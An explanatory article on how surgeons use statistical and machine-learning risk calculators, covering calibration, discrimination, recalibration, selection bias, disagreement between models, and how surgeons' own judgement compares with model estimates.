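# How surgeons use AI risk predictions: deciding on operations, referring to specialist centres and explaining risk to patients

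## What a surgical risk estimate says and where clinicians meet it

Surgical risk prediction uses data from past operations to estimate how likely a patient is to die or suffer complications after a planned operation. Surgeons have had such estimates since the early 1990s, first as points scores and now mostly through web pages, phone apps and programs inside the hospital's record system. A clinician reads the estimate and decides what to do.

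A hypothetical 74-year-old woman with bowel cancer is waiting for an operation to remove part of her colon. Two weeks beforehand, her surgeon opens the American College of Surgeons (ACS) risk calculator, which surgeons usually call NSQIP after the programme that supplies its data, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program. He selects the operation and enters her age, height and weight, whether she smokes or has diabetes, how far she can look after herself, and a few other facts. The calculator then lists possible outcomes with a percentage for each. It gives her risk of death as 4%, labelled above average.

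That 4% is a predicted risk, a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a specified outcome. A risk model is any formula or program, from a points score to a neural network, that calculates such an estimate from patient data.

### What the 4% refers to

Death is easy to define, but the other outcomes on the same screen need more care. The American College of Surgeons' *About the ACS Risk Calculator* lists urinary tract infection as a "serious complication", along with cardiac arrest and kidney failure. A patient who hears that her risk of a serious complication is 25% may well picture something worse than the complications that make up most of that 25%.

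The figure also covers only the 30 days after the operation, because the programme collects complications for only that long, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*. A patient who dies in intensive care on day 35 therefore counts as a survivor. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 machine-learning studies and found models that predicted death over periods from 48 hours to five years. Two models could both be right in giving the same woman risks of 2% and 9% if they cover different periods.

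The percentage is based on a reference population, in this case more than 5 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. The data include only patients who had surgery, not those whom surgeons turned down, so the 4% does not show what would happen to the woman without the operation.

Finally, the estimate assumes that her care will resemble theirs. In *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, Ergin, Ergin and colleagues (2026) ran the calculator on 198 patients who had emergency bowel cancer surgery at a hospital in Istanbul. It predicted that 28.1% would go on to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, but only 2.0% did. Differences in illness are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because deaths in the same group were very close to the prediction. More likely, the Istanbul hospital sends home patients whom an American hospital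 would send to a facility.

### Discrimination, calibration and thresholds

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a patient who has the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than a patient who does not. Suppose five patients have an operation. The two who die had predicted risks of 20% and 6%, and the three who live had predicted risks of 8%, 3% and 2%. Matching each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The model gave the patient who died the higher risk in every pair except the one with risks of 6% and 8%, so the AUROC is five sixths, or 0.83. Ranking at random would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. *Preoperative risk prediction tools that predict morbidity risk in adults undergoing surgery*, a 2025 review for the Welsh health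 service by Wale, Ayres and colleagues, follows the convention that 0.8 is good, 0.7 is fair and 0.6 is poor.

Dividing all five predictions by ten, so that 20% becomes 2%, leaves the AUROC at 0.83 because their order does not change. But the percentages become useless to a patient.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. If 20 do, the model has underpredicted, and the ratio of observed to expected events is 2. A ratio near 1 can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if a model gives 50 patients a 2% risk of death and another 50 an 18% risk, the expected total is ten deaths. If five patients in each group die, the ratio is 1, even though the predicted risk was too low for the first group and too high for the second.

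The Istanbul results show how far the two properties can come apart within one calculator.

| Outcome within 30 days | Average predicted risk | Observed rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.88 |
| Cardiac complication | 3.9% | 14.1% | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 7.3% | 25.3% | 0.77 |
| Surgical site infection | 12.8% | 40.4% | 0.54 |

The calculator ranked patients well by their risk of death and predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly, although with only 25 deaths the true ratio of observed to expected could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.67 and 1.52. It ranked patients moderately well for pneumonia but put the risk at less than a third of the observed rate. A ward could use the pneumonia estimates to decide whose breathing to watch most closely, but a surgeon who quoted them would misinform patients. The ranking for wound infection was little better than chance.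 Differences in definitions may explain part of the shortfall, since the hospital counted the diagnoses its doctors had recorded in the notes without checking them against the American criteria.

A risk threshold is the predicted risk at or above which clinicians take a different action. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) tested MySurgeryRisk, a machine-learning model from the University of Florida, on records from 14 institutions. The study used a threshold of 1% for death in hospital. Among 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 8 would die in hospital. The threshold would flag roughly 165 of the 1,000, including 7 of those 8, so only about 4 in every 100 flagged patients would die.

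Whether 1% is a good threshold depends on what clinicians do with the patients it flags. Ren and colleagues want a flag to prompt extra preparation, such as nutritional support or a visit from a geriatrician, and offering that to 158 people who would have survived anyway does them little harm. Using the same threshold to refuse operations would be indefensible. Ren and colleagues chose 1% with the Youden index, which maximises the share of deaths correctly flagged plus the share of survivors left unflagged. The index does not account for how much harm either kind of mistake does, so it cannot show whether the threshold suits a particular use.

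### From audit scores to machine learning

Copeland, Jones and Walters published POSSUM in 1991 as a scoring system for surgical audit, that is, for judging a hospital's results against the condition of its patients. It combines a physiological score, which includes age, heart and lung function and blood tests, with a score for the severity of the operation. Sevinyan, Tailor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perioperative Risk Prediction in Major Gynaecological Oncology Surgery* that the severity score requires data from the operation itself, as does P-POSSUM, a later version with a slightly different formula. This makes both awkward to use for an estimate beforehand. Heart surgeons got their own score, EuroSCORE, in 1999 and a revised version, EuroSCORE II, in 2012.

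The 2013 ACS calculator was built for the consulting room, using data on 1.4 million operations at 393 hospitals. It covered about 1,500 procedures and used only facts that a surgeon knows before operating. The mathematics has since changed. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe training a machine-learning algorithm on most of a set of 5,020,713 patient records, which fits the "over 5.0 million" that the College now gives for its public calculator. Yet Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues (2026), in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, still class the calculator with logistic regression, the older method of giving each risk factor a fixed weight and adding up the weights. A surgeon evidently could not tell from the screen whether the calculator is a "statistical score" or "AI".

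POTTER, a phone app for emergency surgery, was trained on about 400,000 emergency patients from the same American data. It is a decision tree. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* (2025) explains that each answer determines which question comes next, so a factor can matter a great deal in one kind of patient and not at all in another. A surgeon can in principle trace the path from answers to estimate, but according to *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* (2022), the tree has hundreds of decision points and is hard to follow.

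MySurgeryRisk, which the University of Florida launched in 2019, takes its data from the electronic health record, so surgeons don't have to type it in. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (2022) describes how the program sends the results to surgeons' mobile devices. The version that Ren and colleagues tested uses 99 items per patient, compared with the 20 that a surgeon enters in the ACS calculator. CARES-ML, from Singapore General Hospital, estimates the risk of death within 30 days and the need for intensive care. Its predecessor, CARES, was developed from the records of 100,000 of the hospital's patients. Other models cover a single disease, such as AID-SURG for bowel cancer surgery.

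### What is in routine use

Clinicians still mostly use older statistical tools, such as the ACS calculator. Mevik and colleagues found 19 studies that tested models prospectively, on patients under care at the time. Few of the models had reached everyday practice, and most of those that had were statistical. The machine-learning product that came closest predicts falls in blood pressure during an operation, which concerns the anaesthetist and does not affect the decision to operate. Ren and colleagues report that the clinicians their group asked used the ACS calculator most, because of its credibility and its testing at many hospitals. The multi-hospital version of MySurgeryRisk had not yet begun its pilot when Ren and colleagues published in April 2026.

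The tools in use differ by country. Wale and colleagues list 14 in Wales, including POSSUM, P-POSSUM, the ACS calculator and some that were not designed for surgery, such as a frailty scale. In Japan, a national registry covering more than 4,000 hospitals has its own calculator. *Risk Evaluation of the NCD Risk Calculator for Open Pancreaticoduodenectomy* (2025) notes that for patients aged 65 and over it also predicts delirium, falls and loss of independence, which older patients may dread as much as a complication. Goh (2023) reported in *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* that doctors at Singapore General Hospital began using CARES-ML for all surgery in June 2023. POTTER has been downloaded thousands of times, but the number of people who use it may be smaller.

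Surgeons do not always use the risk tools available to them. Of the 54 British gynaecological cancer clinicians who answered Sevinyan and colleagues' survey, 7.4% used a risk tool for every major operation and 22.2% never used one. *Emergency Laparotomy Risk Assessment* (Hewitt, Milton and colleagues, 2025) cites an Australian audit in which 52% of patients had a risk assessment before an emergency laparotomy (an urgent operation through the abdominal wall). In the paper's own study of South Australian hospitals, the notes recorded an assessment for only 10% of patients.

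### Where it comes up in the working day

For a planned operation, clinicians use the estimate in the weeks beforehand. The surgeon may look it up in clinic while explaining the operation, or bring it to the multidisciplinary team meeting, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and others agree on a treatment plan. In Singapore, the surgeon and anaesthetist assess the patient about ten days ahead, which leaves time to treat problems such as anaemia. The team then recalculates the score with new results just before surgery.

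Emergencies leave less time for all this. The surgeons and trainees whom Hewitt and colleagues interviewed calculated scores on their phones, usually while seeing the patient, talking to a colleague or booking the operating theatre. One consultant had needed two minutes. Several interviewees wanted the record system to do the calculation for them, as it already does for kidney function. The current terms in the American College of Surgeons' *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* don't allow this for the ACS calculator. A hospital's record system may open the calculator in a separate browser window but may not build it in or automate it, so someone has to enter the patient's details by hand.

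### What human oversight means here

In this setting, human oversight means that the model estimates the risk and a clinician makes the decision. Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* that ethics and regulation do not allow clinicians to delegate responsibility for a decision to an algorithm. But a surgeon who is formally responsible may still lack the information, time or authority needed to disagree with the model's estimate.

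The information is partly about the model (which outcome, which patients, which facts went in) and partly about the patient. If the woman with bowel cancer has a serious condition that the ACS calculator has no field for, her surgeon can raise the estimate by one or two standard deviations. This adjustment is crude because it raises the estimated risk of every outcome at once and cannot lower any of them. Doctors using CARES-ML can adjust the score in either direction.

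The people who usually calculate risk scores have little time. By the time an admitting registrar, a surgeon in training, has seen one emergency patient and made a plan, several more referrals may be waiting. The registrar can obtain a score in two minutes, but that is probably too little time to consider whether it fits the patient.

Junior doctors told Hewitt and colleagues that they calculated or skipped a score depending on what they knew of the consultant on call. A trainee who decides on that basis is unlikely to challenge how the consultant interprets the result. Some junior doctors also felt unable to provide the inputs a score required, such as the expected blood loss for an operation that had not yet begun.

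### Local hospitals and specialist centres

A specialist centre is a tertiary hospital with the staff, patient numbers or equipment for cases that local hospitals do not usually treat. Many local hospitals routinely remove bowel cancers, but their surgeons can refer a patient who is frail or has several other illnesses to a specialist centre if the operation can wait. Emergency surgery often cannot wait, so a small hospital may have to perform operations well outside its usual work. Hewitt and colleagues' interviewees thought risk scores were especially helpful in this situation, and one consultant had used them when arguing against a transfer with surgeons elsewhere.

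The ACS calculator would show the woman's 4% at either kind of hospital, because none of the patient details the surgeon enters describes the intensive care unit or the team on duty. Some evidence suggests that these things matter. In the Florida data, the type of operation had the most influence on predicted risk, followed by the clinician's specialty. When Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity, it became the second most influential factor for almost every complication and the most influential for kidney injury, although the predictions overall were hardly more accurate. Their models were also less reliable for patients transferred from another hospital, probably because details of the earlier care were missing from the record.

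## Checking whether the estimate holds for this hospital and this patient

The 4% estimate for the woman with bowel cancer could mislead her surgeon in several ways. He can quickly check on screen that the calculator has the right operation, the right outcome and plausible facts about her. His department has to check whether the calculator's percentages match the hospital's own results, which takes past records and someone to analyse them. The surgeon also has to judge whether she resembles the patients in the model's data.

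### Operation, outcome and inputs

An operation does not always match an entry on a calculator's list. A surgeon who plans to remove a woman's ovaries, uterus and a length of bowel may have to choose the nearest single procedure, so the estimate will be for a smaller operation. Apelian (2026) writes in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that general calculators predict poorly in gynaecological cancer surgery, and presents a specialised one, GO SOAR, which uses data on 1,811 patients. In a test on 416 other patients, the shorter of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.80 for death within 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.93).

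When the tools were set to leave 90% of survivors unflagged, GO SOAR flagged a larger share of the patients who died than POSSUM, the ACS calculator or the other general tools did. The full version flagged 57.1% of them and the short version 42.9%. Those percentages match four and three deaths out of seven, and if there were only seven deaths, the two versions differed by a single patient. Gynaecological surgeons have reason to doubt the general calculators, but little basis yet for trusting GO SOAR much more.

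The name of an outcome can also mislead. Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, built models from 35,702 operations at three Japanese hospitals. Their "major complications" were death in hospital, an unplanned second operation, prolonged ventilation, new dialysis and infection. At least one of these happened to 10.9% of patients, but 9.7% had an infection, defined as at least 72 hours of non-preventive antibiotics after surgery. Only 3.0% had any of the other four. A predicted risk of 11% is therefore mostly the risk of needing a course of antibiotics. Heart attacks that patients survive do not count, because the hospitals did not routinely run the blood test that detects them, so a surgeon worried about a patient's heart would learn very little from the estimate.

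Like POSSUM, some of these models need data from the operation, and they also use the patient's pulse and blood pressure six hours after surgery. They can help ward staff decide which patients to watch.

Inputs are easy to check when the surgeon types them in, but much harder when a program takes them from the hospital record. Thai (2026), in *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)*, interviewed 27 nurses and clinicians who had used the Singapore model. They gave its opaque inputs as one reason for trusting it less.

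Surgeons may not see how a program has handled a patient's data before estimating the risk. Nishino and colleagues' program uses blood tests from up to 60 days before surgery and, where a result is missing, fills in a value estimated from the patient's other data. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was missing for 10.4% of patients, and it was among the most influential inputs to the models that use only data from before surgery. The program also replaces any reading beyond the top or bottom 0.5% with the reading at that limit. This protects against typing errors, but it also makes a very ill patient look slightly less ill. A surgeon could quickly spot old or estimated values if the screen showed the date of each input and marked the ones the program had filled in.

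### Calibration from one hospital to the next

Nishino and colleagues built each model on data from two of their three hospitals and tested it on the third, rotating until they had tested on every hospital. They summarised calibration with a slope, which should be 1, and an intercept, which should be 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In this study, negative intercepts went with predictions that were too high overall.

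For the three hospitals combined, the models that included data from during and after surgery had slopes of about 0.88 to 0.90 and intercepts between −0.37 and −0.22. The researchers had already adjusted the predictions to fit the two hospitals that supplied the training data, but the adjustment did not carry over fully to the third. At one hospital, the logistic regression model erred in the opposite direction, with a slope of 1.24 and an intercept of 0.58.

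Complication rates at the three hospitals were close, between 9.7% and 11.8%, so nobody would have spotted a problem by comparing them. The hospitals differed more in their patients' ages, the kinds of operation they did and how much fluid they gave during surgery.

Calibration worsened less over time than between hospitals, even though the three Japanese hospitals belong to one university. When the researchers trained the same kinds of model on patients from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on patients from January 2024 to March 2025 at the same hospitals, calibration was close to ideal, with slopes between 1.00 and 1.05. Good results on later patients from the original hospitals therefore do not show that the percentages will hold elsewhere. Calibration can worsen far more when a model is used in another country, as the pneumonia and discharge predictions in Istanbul showed.

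Discrimination varies between hospitals too. *National Multi-Institutional Validation of a Surgical Transfusion Risk Prediction Model* (2024) tested S-PATH, a model that predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion. Its median AUROC across hospitals was 0.90, with the middle half of hospitals between 0.85 and 0.94. None of the hospital characteristics in the study explained the differences. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, since small hospitals transfuse few patients. Still, surgeons cannot tell how well a model will perform at their hospital from the kind of hospital it is.

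*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system for severe infection, on the basis of the vendor's own unpublished testing. The model did substantially worse when independent researchers tested it. A newer deep-learning model estimates, during surgery, the patient's risk of dying afterwards. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Predicts Postoperative Mortality in 11 Milliseconds*, it still needs to be calibrated at individual sites before clinical use.

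### Recalibrating an estimate

A hospital can often correct a model without rebuilding it. Suppose a surgeon works at a hospital where 2% of patients die, and uses a model developed where 4% died. The model predicts an 8% risk of death for one patient. The usual correction works on odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen.

- The odds of death were 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.0417 at the original hospital and are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 at the new one.
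- Dividing the new odds by the original odds gives a correction factor of 0.49.
- The patient's predicted odds are 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.0870. Multiplying by 0.49 gives 0.0426.
- Converting back to a probability, 0.0426 / 1.0426 = 4.1%.

If the hospital books an intensive care bed for everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more, this patient would get one based on the original estimate but not the corrected one. The same is true for every patient whose original estimate is between 5% and about 9.7%.

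Halving the 8% would have given nearly the same answer, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small. The two methods differ more at higher risks. An original estimate of 60% becomes 42% by the odds method and 30% by halving. At a hospital with twice the original death rate, doubling would turn 60% into an impossible 120%.

The correction assumes that the two hospitals treat similar patients and that those at the new hospital do better for reasons the model doesn't include, such as better nursing. If fewer die there only because the patients are younger and fitter, the model's estimates already reflect that, because they are based on age and illness. Its average prediction for these patients will be about 2%, and cutting the estimates again would count the same advantage twice. Before correcting any estimates, the department should run the model on its own past patients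 and compare the average prediction with the actual death rate. If 2% died, the correction is justified if the model predicts 4% on average, but if it predicts 2%, the patient's estimate should stay at 8%.

A hospital may also have done too few operations to correct the estimate precisely. If ten patients have died in 500 such operations, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. The patient's corrected risk would be 2.1% at the lower end and 7.2% at the upper end. The 5% threshold lies between these, so 500 operations are too few to settle whether she needs the bed. With 100 deaths in 5,000 operations, the interval narrows to roughly 1.6% to 2.4%, and the corrected risk stays below 5% across that range.

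This correction also cannot improve a poor ranking, like the one for wound infection in Istanbul, or fix a slope that is too steep or too shallow. Fixing the slope requires a second correction and more data to estimate it. Departments have to repeat the work from time to time, partly because acting on a model's estimates changes later outcomes.

### Patients unlike those in the data

A model can be well calibrated for a hospital and still be based on very few patients like the one being assessed. Nishino and colleagues excluded emergency, heart and major vascular surgery. Of the remaining patients, 84.9% were in the two fittest classes of the American Society of Anesthesiologists scale, which grades general health before an anaesthetic. Only 123 of the 35,702 were in class IV, meaning they had an illness that constantly threatened their lives. The program will still produce a percentage for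 a class IV patient, but the percentage doesn't show how few such patients it is based on.

A second problem is that the data include only patients whom surgeons chose to operate on, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose 100 frail patients have identical records, which don't show that 40 of them can climb a flight of stairs and 60 cannot. The operation would kill 5% of those who can and 20% of those who cannot. Surgeons see the patients walk into clinic, so they operate on all 40 of the stronger patients but only ten of the weaker ones. Two patients in each group die, making four deaths in 50 operations, so the model estimates an 8% risk for patients with this record.

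If a surgeon looks up one of the 50 patients whom colleagues turned down, the model gives 8%, but the real risk is 20%. Checking calibration against the hospital's own results would not reveal the error, because those results also come only from patients who had surgery, and for them 8% is right. The estimate is most misleading when a surgeon uses it to reconsider a refusal. Some developers try to recover part of the missing information by giving the model the surgeon's own judgement as an input. Without that input, the surgeon has to ask whether colleagues would normally operate on a similar patient, and treat the estimate as too low if they would not.

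### How far models disagree about one patient

The woman's 4% is an estimated death rate for people who match her on the 20 facts her surgeon entered. If the form had a 21st question, she would belong to a different group, perhaps with a different rate. So even a patient who resembles those in the data has no single true risk. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much one person's estimate depends on decisions that the user never sees. They studied estimates of the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, which help decide whether to refer a woman to a specialist cancer surgeon. Their main data came from 1,122 patients who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, so the selection problem applies here too. They set 100 patients aside and trained 59,400 models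 to estimate the risk for each of them.

The models differed in ways that the researchers sort into three kinds of uncertainty.

- Estimation uncertainty comes from the particular patients who happen to be in the training data. The researchers drew 100 random training samples for every version of the model.
- Model uncertainty comes from the modeller's choices. They tried 33 approaches, including logistic regression and several methods that combine many decision trees.
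- Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in measurement and in patients. They used six ways of defining tumour measurements and handling missing results, and training data from hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö.

There were 594 versions (33 × 6 × 3), and 100 samples of each made 59,400 models. The researchers repeated the exercise with larger training samples, which they generated artificially from the real data.

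When only the training sample changed, more data made the estimates much more consistent. The middle 95% of the estimates for the same woman spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 patients in each sample, and 4 points with 10,000. When the modelling choices, measurements and hospitals changed as well, the average span was 39 points even with 10,000 patients, and for one woman it was 99 points. At a threshold of 10%, which is common in this field, an average of 11% of the models trained on 10,000 patients would have led to a different decision from the majority, only slightly fewer than the 12% with 400 patients.

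This happened even though the models looked good by the usual tests. Their average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, and average calibration was about the same whether the researchers varied everything or only the sample.

The spans would be narrower for death after surgery, because estimates for a rare event cluster near zero, and 37% of the tumours in the ovarian data were cancerous. The calculation also weights all 594 versions equally, though an experienced statistician might reject some of them. On the other hand, all the models used the same six facts about each patient. Real calculators use different sets of facts, so their estimates would differ more.

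A confidence interval printed beside a risk estimate normally covers only estimation uncertainty. The ACS calculator draws on so many operations that this interval could be very narrow for a common procedure, yet it would leave out the larger sources of doubt. The estimate's distance from the threshold is a better guide to how far a surgeon can rely on it. If the threshold is 5%, another reasonable model could easily put a patient with a predicted risk of 4% or 6% on the other side. That is much less likely at 0.5% or 30%. Running a second calculator is a quick way to check, provided both cover the same outcome and the same period.

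Barreñada and colleagues argue that using a model is justified if it improves decisions across a whole population, even if its estimates for individuals remain unreliable. That is a sound argument for a hospital choosing a policy, but it is less reassuring for a patient near the threshold, whose referral may depend on which of two equally good models the hospital uses.

### Whether complex models predict better

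*Artificial Intelligence in Surgery Revisited* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that machine-learning tools often beat the older risk scores but perform worse when researchers test them on outside data. A hospital choosing between models therefore can't assume that the most sophisticated one will be the most accurate. Beating an older score is also an easy test, because the newer model usually has more recent data and more facts about each patient. A fairer test applies both logistic regression and machine learning to the same patients.

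*Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of abdominal surgery, with 372,343 patients. Machine learning had a higher AUROC than logistic regression, by 0.058 for death within 30 days and 0.051 for death within 90 days. In 100 pairs of patients, each with one who died and one who survived, machine learning would correctly give the higher risk to the patient who died in about five or six more pairs.

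The true gain may well be smaller. The confidence interval for the 30-day figure runs from 0.013 to 0.102, and the studies' results varied widely. The reviewers rated none of the studies at low risk of bias, often because the researchers had not tested their models on data from elsewhere or might have fitted them too closely to their own data. Flexible models are more prone to overfitting, so weak testing tends to favour them. Few of the studies reported calibration.

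Larger and more careful comparisons show smaller gaps. Yesil (2026), in *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk*, summarises a benchmark that trained models on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024. Every model used the same 69 facts from before surgery. The best model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.755 to 0.955 across four outcomes, and those of logistic regression were only 0.010 to 0.030 lower.

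With only facts from before surgery, logistic regression scored 0.784 in the Japanese data and the best machine-learning method scored 0.791. Adding seven facts from during and just after the operation raised every method's score by about 0.025, more than three times the gain from changing the method. The preoperative logistic regression was also slightly better calibrated than the two models it was compared with when moved between hospitals.

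Yesil concludes that "the math is already good enough" and that hospitals should focus on data and on how clinicians use the scores. That seems right for the data registries now collect, but it may not hold for other kinds. Yesil allows that neural networks might gain a larger advantage with written notes or continuous monitor readings. Newer methods for tables of data are also improving. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, which were not specifically surgical. Foundation models, which are trained in advance on large amounts of other data, did best as a group. Methods based on decision trees performed nearly as well, and often did better when computing time or training cost was limited.

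Language models could in principle use information that a table leaves out, such as a note that a patient arrived in a wheelchair. In the benchmark that Yesil describes, researchers used language models to turn patient data into numbers for a separate classifier. The results were no better than those of models built for tables, but the language models were given only the same 69 facts, without any notes.

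A 2025 study did use notes from before surgery. Periop Leader (2025), a newsletter, reports that for every 100 patients who had a complication, language models identified up to 39 more than an older way of turning words into numbers. More of the models' predictions were right than the ACS calculator's (higher accuracy), and a smaller share of their warnings were false alarms (higher precision). But the calculator identified more of the patients who went on to have complications (higher sensitivity). Sensitivity matters more than accuracy when complications are rare, because a model that never predicts one is right about nearly everybody.

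Another option is to ask a language model for the prediction directly, as Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025) did for death within 30 days of surgery in *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*. Because language models can get facts wrong, the researchers had theirs draw on retrieved medical reference material.

The 2025 results from these two studies are a poor guide to what current general-purpose models can do, because the models have improved so much since. But a surgeon who types a case into a chatbot gets a percentage that doesn't refer to a defined group of patients, and perhaps not to a stated outcome or period. A department can check a chatbot's estimates as it would any other model's, by recording them before surgery and comparing them with what happens. Checking estimates of the risk of death would take thousands of patients,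 and the department would have to start again whenever the vendor replaced the model.

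## Combining the surgeon's judgement with the model's estimate

A department can test its surgeons' estimates in the same way as a chatbot's. Researchers have tested surgeons' estimates since the 1980s and found that surgeons rank patients by risk nearly as well as most risk models, but overestimate the risk of death. A formula that combines the surgeon's estimate with the model's usually ranks patients slightly better than either alone. Showing clinicians the model's estimate and letting them combine it with their own has had mixed results.

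### How accurate surgeons are on their own

*Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) covers 27 studies and 20,898 patients. Surgeons overestimated the risk of death in all but one of the studies that measured it. In the largest, of 5,099 heart surgery patients, the surgeons' estimates averaged 5.6% and a statistical model's averaged 4.3%, but 3.3% of the patients died. In six of the seven studies that compared AUROCs for death, a risk score did better than the surgeons.

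*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025), a newer review from Oxford, covers 34 studies and 33,657 patients, though many of the studies also appear in the earlier review. Surgeons' unaided judgement predicted death with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.90. In every study at least one risk score did better, by 0.05 on average. The real gap may be smaller, because some researchers tested a score on the same patients they had used to build it, and some gave the surgeons only a written summary of each case.

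Part of the overestimation may come from surgeons thinking about a longer period than the researchers had in mind. In a study of 181 high-risk coronary bypass patients, surgeons' estimates of the risk of death averaged 12%, which was about twice the 30-day death rate of 6.1% but close to the 180-day rate of 11%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because surgeons also overestimate when the period is clear. In a study of 537 leg amputations, consultants gave separate estimates for 30 days and one year, and predicted 1.8 times the actual death rate at 30 days and 1.2 times at one year. Yang, Mullan and colleagues suggest that surgeons also err on the side of caution and remember deaths better than uneventful recoveries.

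A surgeon who says 12% and a calculator that gives 7% may therefore simply be looking at different periods.

Surgeons find complications harder to predict than death. In the Oxford review, their predictions of complications had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.78 and were not consistently too high or too low. Risk scores did better than surgeons in five of seven comparisons and worse in two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

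Surgeons are especially bad at predicting an anastomotic leak, which is a leak from a new join in the bowel. In two studies that Dilaver and colleagues reviewed, with 274 patients in total, surgeons gave their estimates after the operation. They expected about half as many leaks as occurred and ranked patients by risk no better than chance. In the smaller study, an online leak calculator had an AUROC of 0.84 and the surgeons 0.4, but only about eight of the 83 patients had a leak. The test is also unfair to surgeons, because they rarely make a join they expect to leak.

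Surgeons are also weak at predicting long-term results, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.75 in the studies that reported them. They seldom follow patients for more than a year, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Experience does not seem to improve surgeons' predictions consistently. Dilaver and colleagues found that trainees tended to predict better than senior surgeons in three of four studies, while Yang, Mullan and colleagues found the opposite in three of four. Feedback looks more promising. In one study, surgeons estimated the risk of complications for one group of patients, learned the outcomes, and then assessed a second group. Their AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The second group may have been slightly easier to rank, since POSSUM's AUROC also rose, but only from 0.76 to 0.79.

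Both reviews cover only patients who had surgery. They therefore reveal nothing about how accurately surgeons judge the patients they turn down.

### Adding judgement to a risk score

The simplest way to collect a surgeon's judgement is to ask one question. Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2023) did this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for *Quantifying the Prognostic Value of Preoperative Surgeon Intuition*. According to the American College of Surgeons (ACS), surgeons received a text message just before each operation asking whether the patient's risk of complications or death was lower than average, average or higher than average. The researchers collected answers for 216 patients and also built a model from the data that the ACS calculator uses, with records of 9,182 patients at the same hospital.

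The surgeons' answers had an AUROC of 0.70 and the calculator model 0.83. Combining them gave 0.86 for senior surgeons and 0.87 for trainees. The gain over the calculator is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the senior surgeons' combined figure runs from 0.79 to 0.93, which includes the calculator's 0.83. The trainees' own answers scored only 0.56, little better than chance, so nearly all of the combined model's ability to rank their patients must have come from the calculator. However, the surgeons had only three possible answers to choose from, which left many patients tied and makes the surgeons look worse than they might with a percentage scale.

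A much larger study, *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020), covered 22,631 patients who had surgery during one week of 2017 at 274 hospitals in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Before each operation, the patient's team chose one of six percentage ranges for the risk of death within 30 days, from under 1% to over 50%. The researchers compared these answers with several risk scores, of which the best was the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a logistic regression model that uses six facts known before surgery (*Perioperative risk scores*).

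For 17,845 of the patients, clinicians had used no risk tool, except in some cases the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) class. In this group, clinicians' estimates had an AUROC of 0.886 and SORT's had 0.900, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A formula combining the two reached 0.920, significantly better than either alone. Most of its improvement over clinicians alone came from correctly lowering their risk estimates.

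Wong and colleagues think the clinicians added information that SORT leaves out, such as frailty, the severity of other illnesses and how difficult the operation would be. They built and tested the formula on the same patients. They corrected the 0.920 statistically for this, but the correction does not replace a test on new patients. They also point out that a team may take extra care with a patient it considers high-risk. If a team books an intensive care bed for a patient it thinks has a 20% chance of dying, and the patient survives because of that care, the estimate will look too high.

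The amputation study tested the combined formula on other patients. For death within 30 days, consultants had an AUROC of 0.79, SORT 0.72 and the combined formula 0.77, so consultants ranked patients slightly better without the formula. But the formula's percentages were much closer to the actual death rate. It predicted 0.85 deaths for every one that occurred, compared with 1.81 for consultants and 0.55 for SORT alone. The formula would therefore have helped a surgeon a good deal in quoting a percentage risk, but not in judging which of two patients was at greater risk.

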